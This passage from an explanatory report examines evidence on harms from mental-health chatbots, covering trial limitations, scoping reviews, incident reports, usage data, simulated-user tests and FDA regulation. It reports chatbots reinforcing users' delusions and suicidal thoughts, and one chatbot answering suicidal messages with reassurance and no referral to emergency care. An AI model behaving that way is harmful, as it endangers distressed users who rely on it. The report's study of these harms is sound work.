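Filters also limit what these trials can show about harm. Woebot's generative version screened every incoming message and checked every reply before the user saw it, and the researchers in the UK advice trial filtered the chatbot's replies too. These trials tested a chatbot together with its safeguards, which is useful if the public version has the same safeguards. If it doesn't, the trial can't show how the blocked replies would have affected users.

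Human supervision also makes harm harder to detect. Because Therabot's staff corrected its inappropriate replies, nobody knows whether those replies would have hurt anyone. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a 2026 pilot study, 8% of participants triggered a safety alert. A clinician reviewed every alert, and none was urgent enough for a phone call. But the study had excluded people at higher risk, so it can't show how common urgent alerts would be among ordinary users.

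Researchers can recover some of the lost information by reporting how many replies the filter blocked, how often staff stepped in and why. Birk and colleagues also ask for details of who watches the conversations, what they can see and when they act, since a vague promise of human oversight may reassure people without protecting them.

### Evidence from outside trials

Trials can rule out large, common harms among fairly healthy volunteers, but researchers need other evidence on rare harms and on people in crisis. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 articles. The 32 general discussion papers among them name 22 kinds of risk, from false information to emotional dependence, but mostly without data on how common or severe these are.

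Almost none of this literature is experimental. Of 29 studies on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 scored chatbots' replies to invented messages. Of 36 articles on dependence, 19 reported correlations at a single point in time. Of seven on "AI psychosis", the idea that chatbots can feed delusions, six were theoretical. Diel and colleagues report finding no randomised trials focused on harm, although they discuss the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues. Diel and colleagues looked only for harms and did not grade the studies' quality, and they warn against concluding that chatbots' risks outweigh their benefits.

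**Incident reports** from families, doctors, journalists and lawsuits can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure. Diel and colleagues mention lawsuits alleging that chatbots reinforced the suicidal thoughts of users who later died, and reports of people whose delusions grew during long conversations. A full transcript can show what the chatbot wrote and how the conversation developed. But reports can't show how common such cases are, or what would have happened without the chatbot. If 1 person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year and a billion people use a chatbot, about 100,000 users will die by suicide each year even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone, and some of them will have discussed suicide with it.

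Operators' usage data cover far more people than any trial. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, showed signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. This estimate indicates how many distressed people may be using ChatGPT, but not whether ChatGPT made them better or worse. It also depends on OpenAI's own software for classifying conversations, which outsiders have not checked. Even a low error rate can distort the count of something rare. If 0.15% of users are in severe distress, and the software correctly flags 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, more than 40% of the people it flags will not be in severe distress.

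Long cohort studies, which follow the same people for months or years, can detect slow changes that a four-week trial misses. One study that Diel and colleagues describe surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This fits the idea that distressed people seek out chatbots, though two surveys are weak evidence against harm. Because cohort studies are not randomised, other differences between participants may explain their results, and the people who fare worst may drop out. Detecting rare events also requires tens of thousands of participants, and preferably access to their hospital records.

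Tests with simulated users can cover the crises that trials exclude. Researchers write messages from an imaginary suicidal or delusional person, or have another AI play the part, and experts score the chatbot's replies. Researchers can run thousands of these conversations without endangering anyone and repeat them after every update. One study found that chatbots were more likely to reinforce delusions when the imaginary user expressed them subtly than when they were expressed openly. In another, a chatbot called HopeBot answered suicidal messages with general reassurance instead of directing the user to emergency care.

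The weakness of these tests is that real people behave differently. Diel and colleagues note that testers usually start a new conversation, while real users may have months of history with the chatbot, and that replies get worse as a conversation goes on. A real user might also ignore a bad reply. Woebot's developers tested its generative version with up to 42 invented users and found no violations of their rules on clinical advice, diagnoses and offensive language. In the trial with real users that followed, they recorded four instances of undesired behaviour, including a message that endorsed being hungover, but none did serious harm.

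Each source can make up for some of another's weaknesses. If a family reports that a chatbot encouraged a delusion, testers can check how often the current version does so, and the operator can search for similar conversations. Researchers could then follow the users who had those conversations, if they consent. Only the operator can do the search, which is a problem if nobody requires it to.

### Who has to collect this evidence?

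In a trial, researchers are responsible for monitoring participants. Once a product is on the market, the duty to monitor users depends largely on how the law classifies the product. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence from makers of medical devices, which include some software.

On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines these as digital products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. According to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation*, the committee emphasised safety monitoring after a product's release, definitions of adverse events specific to AI, and ways to refer users in crisis to a human. These measures would address several gaps in the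 trials.

These rules would not necessarily apply to ChatGPT. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by explaining that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. Such tools can fall outside the rules because the definition of a medical device depends on what a product is intended to do. Suppose two companies sell the same chatbot, and one advertises it as a treatment for depression while the other advertises it as a friend. The first company is selling a medical device, but the second may not be, even if just as many of its users are depressed. Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* reports that the FDA does not regulate most AI mental health tools now available.

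This arrangement may also discourage research. A company that ran a good trial and advertised that its chatbot reduces depression would be making a medical claim, and could face demands for evidence that a competitor making no such claim would avoid.

The FDA is still working out its approach to generative AI devices. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much damage a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health care providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments.

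The Chamber, a business federation, supports the two-part approach but wants it to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. A practical argument for that limit is that people find comfort in many products, including search engines and novels, and no maker could run a trial for every use. But the argument is weaker for a company that knows many people use its chatbot for emotional support and can measure how many of them seem to be in crisis. OpenAI has published an estimate of that number for ChatGPT without making any medical claim for the product, so a duty to monitor could depend on how people use a product as well as how its maker advertises it.
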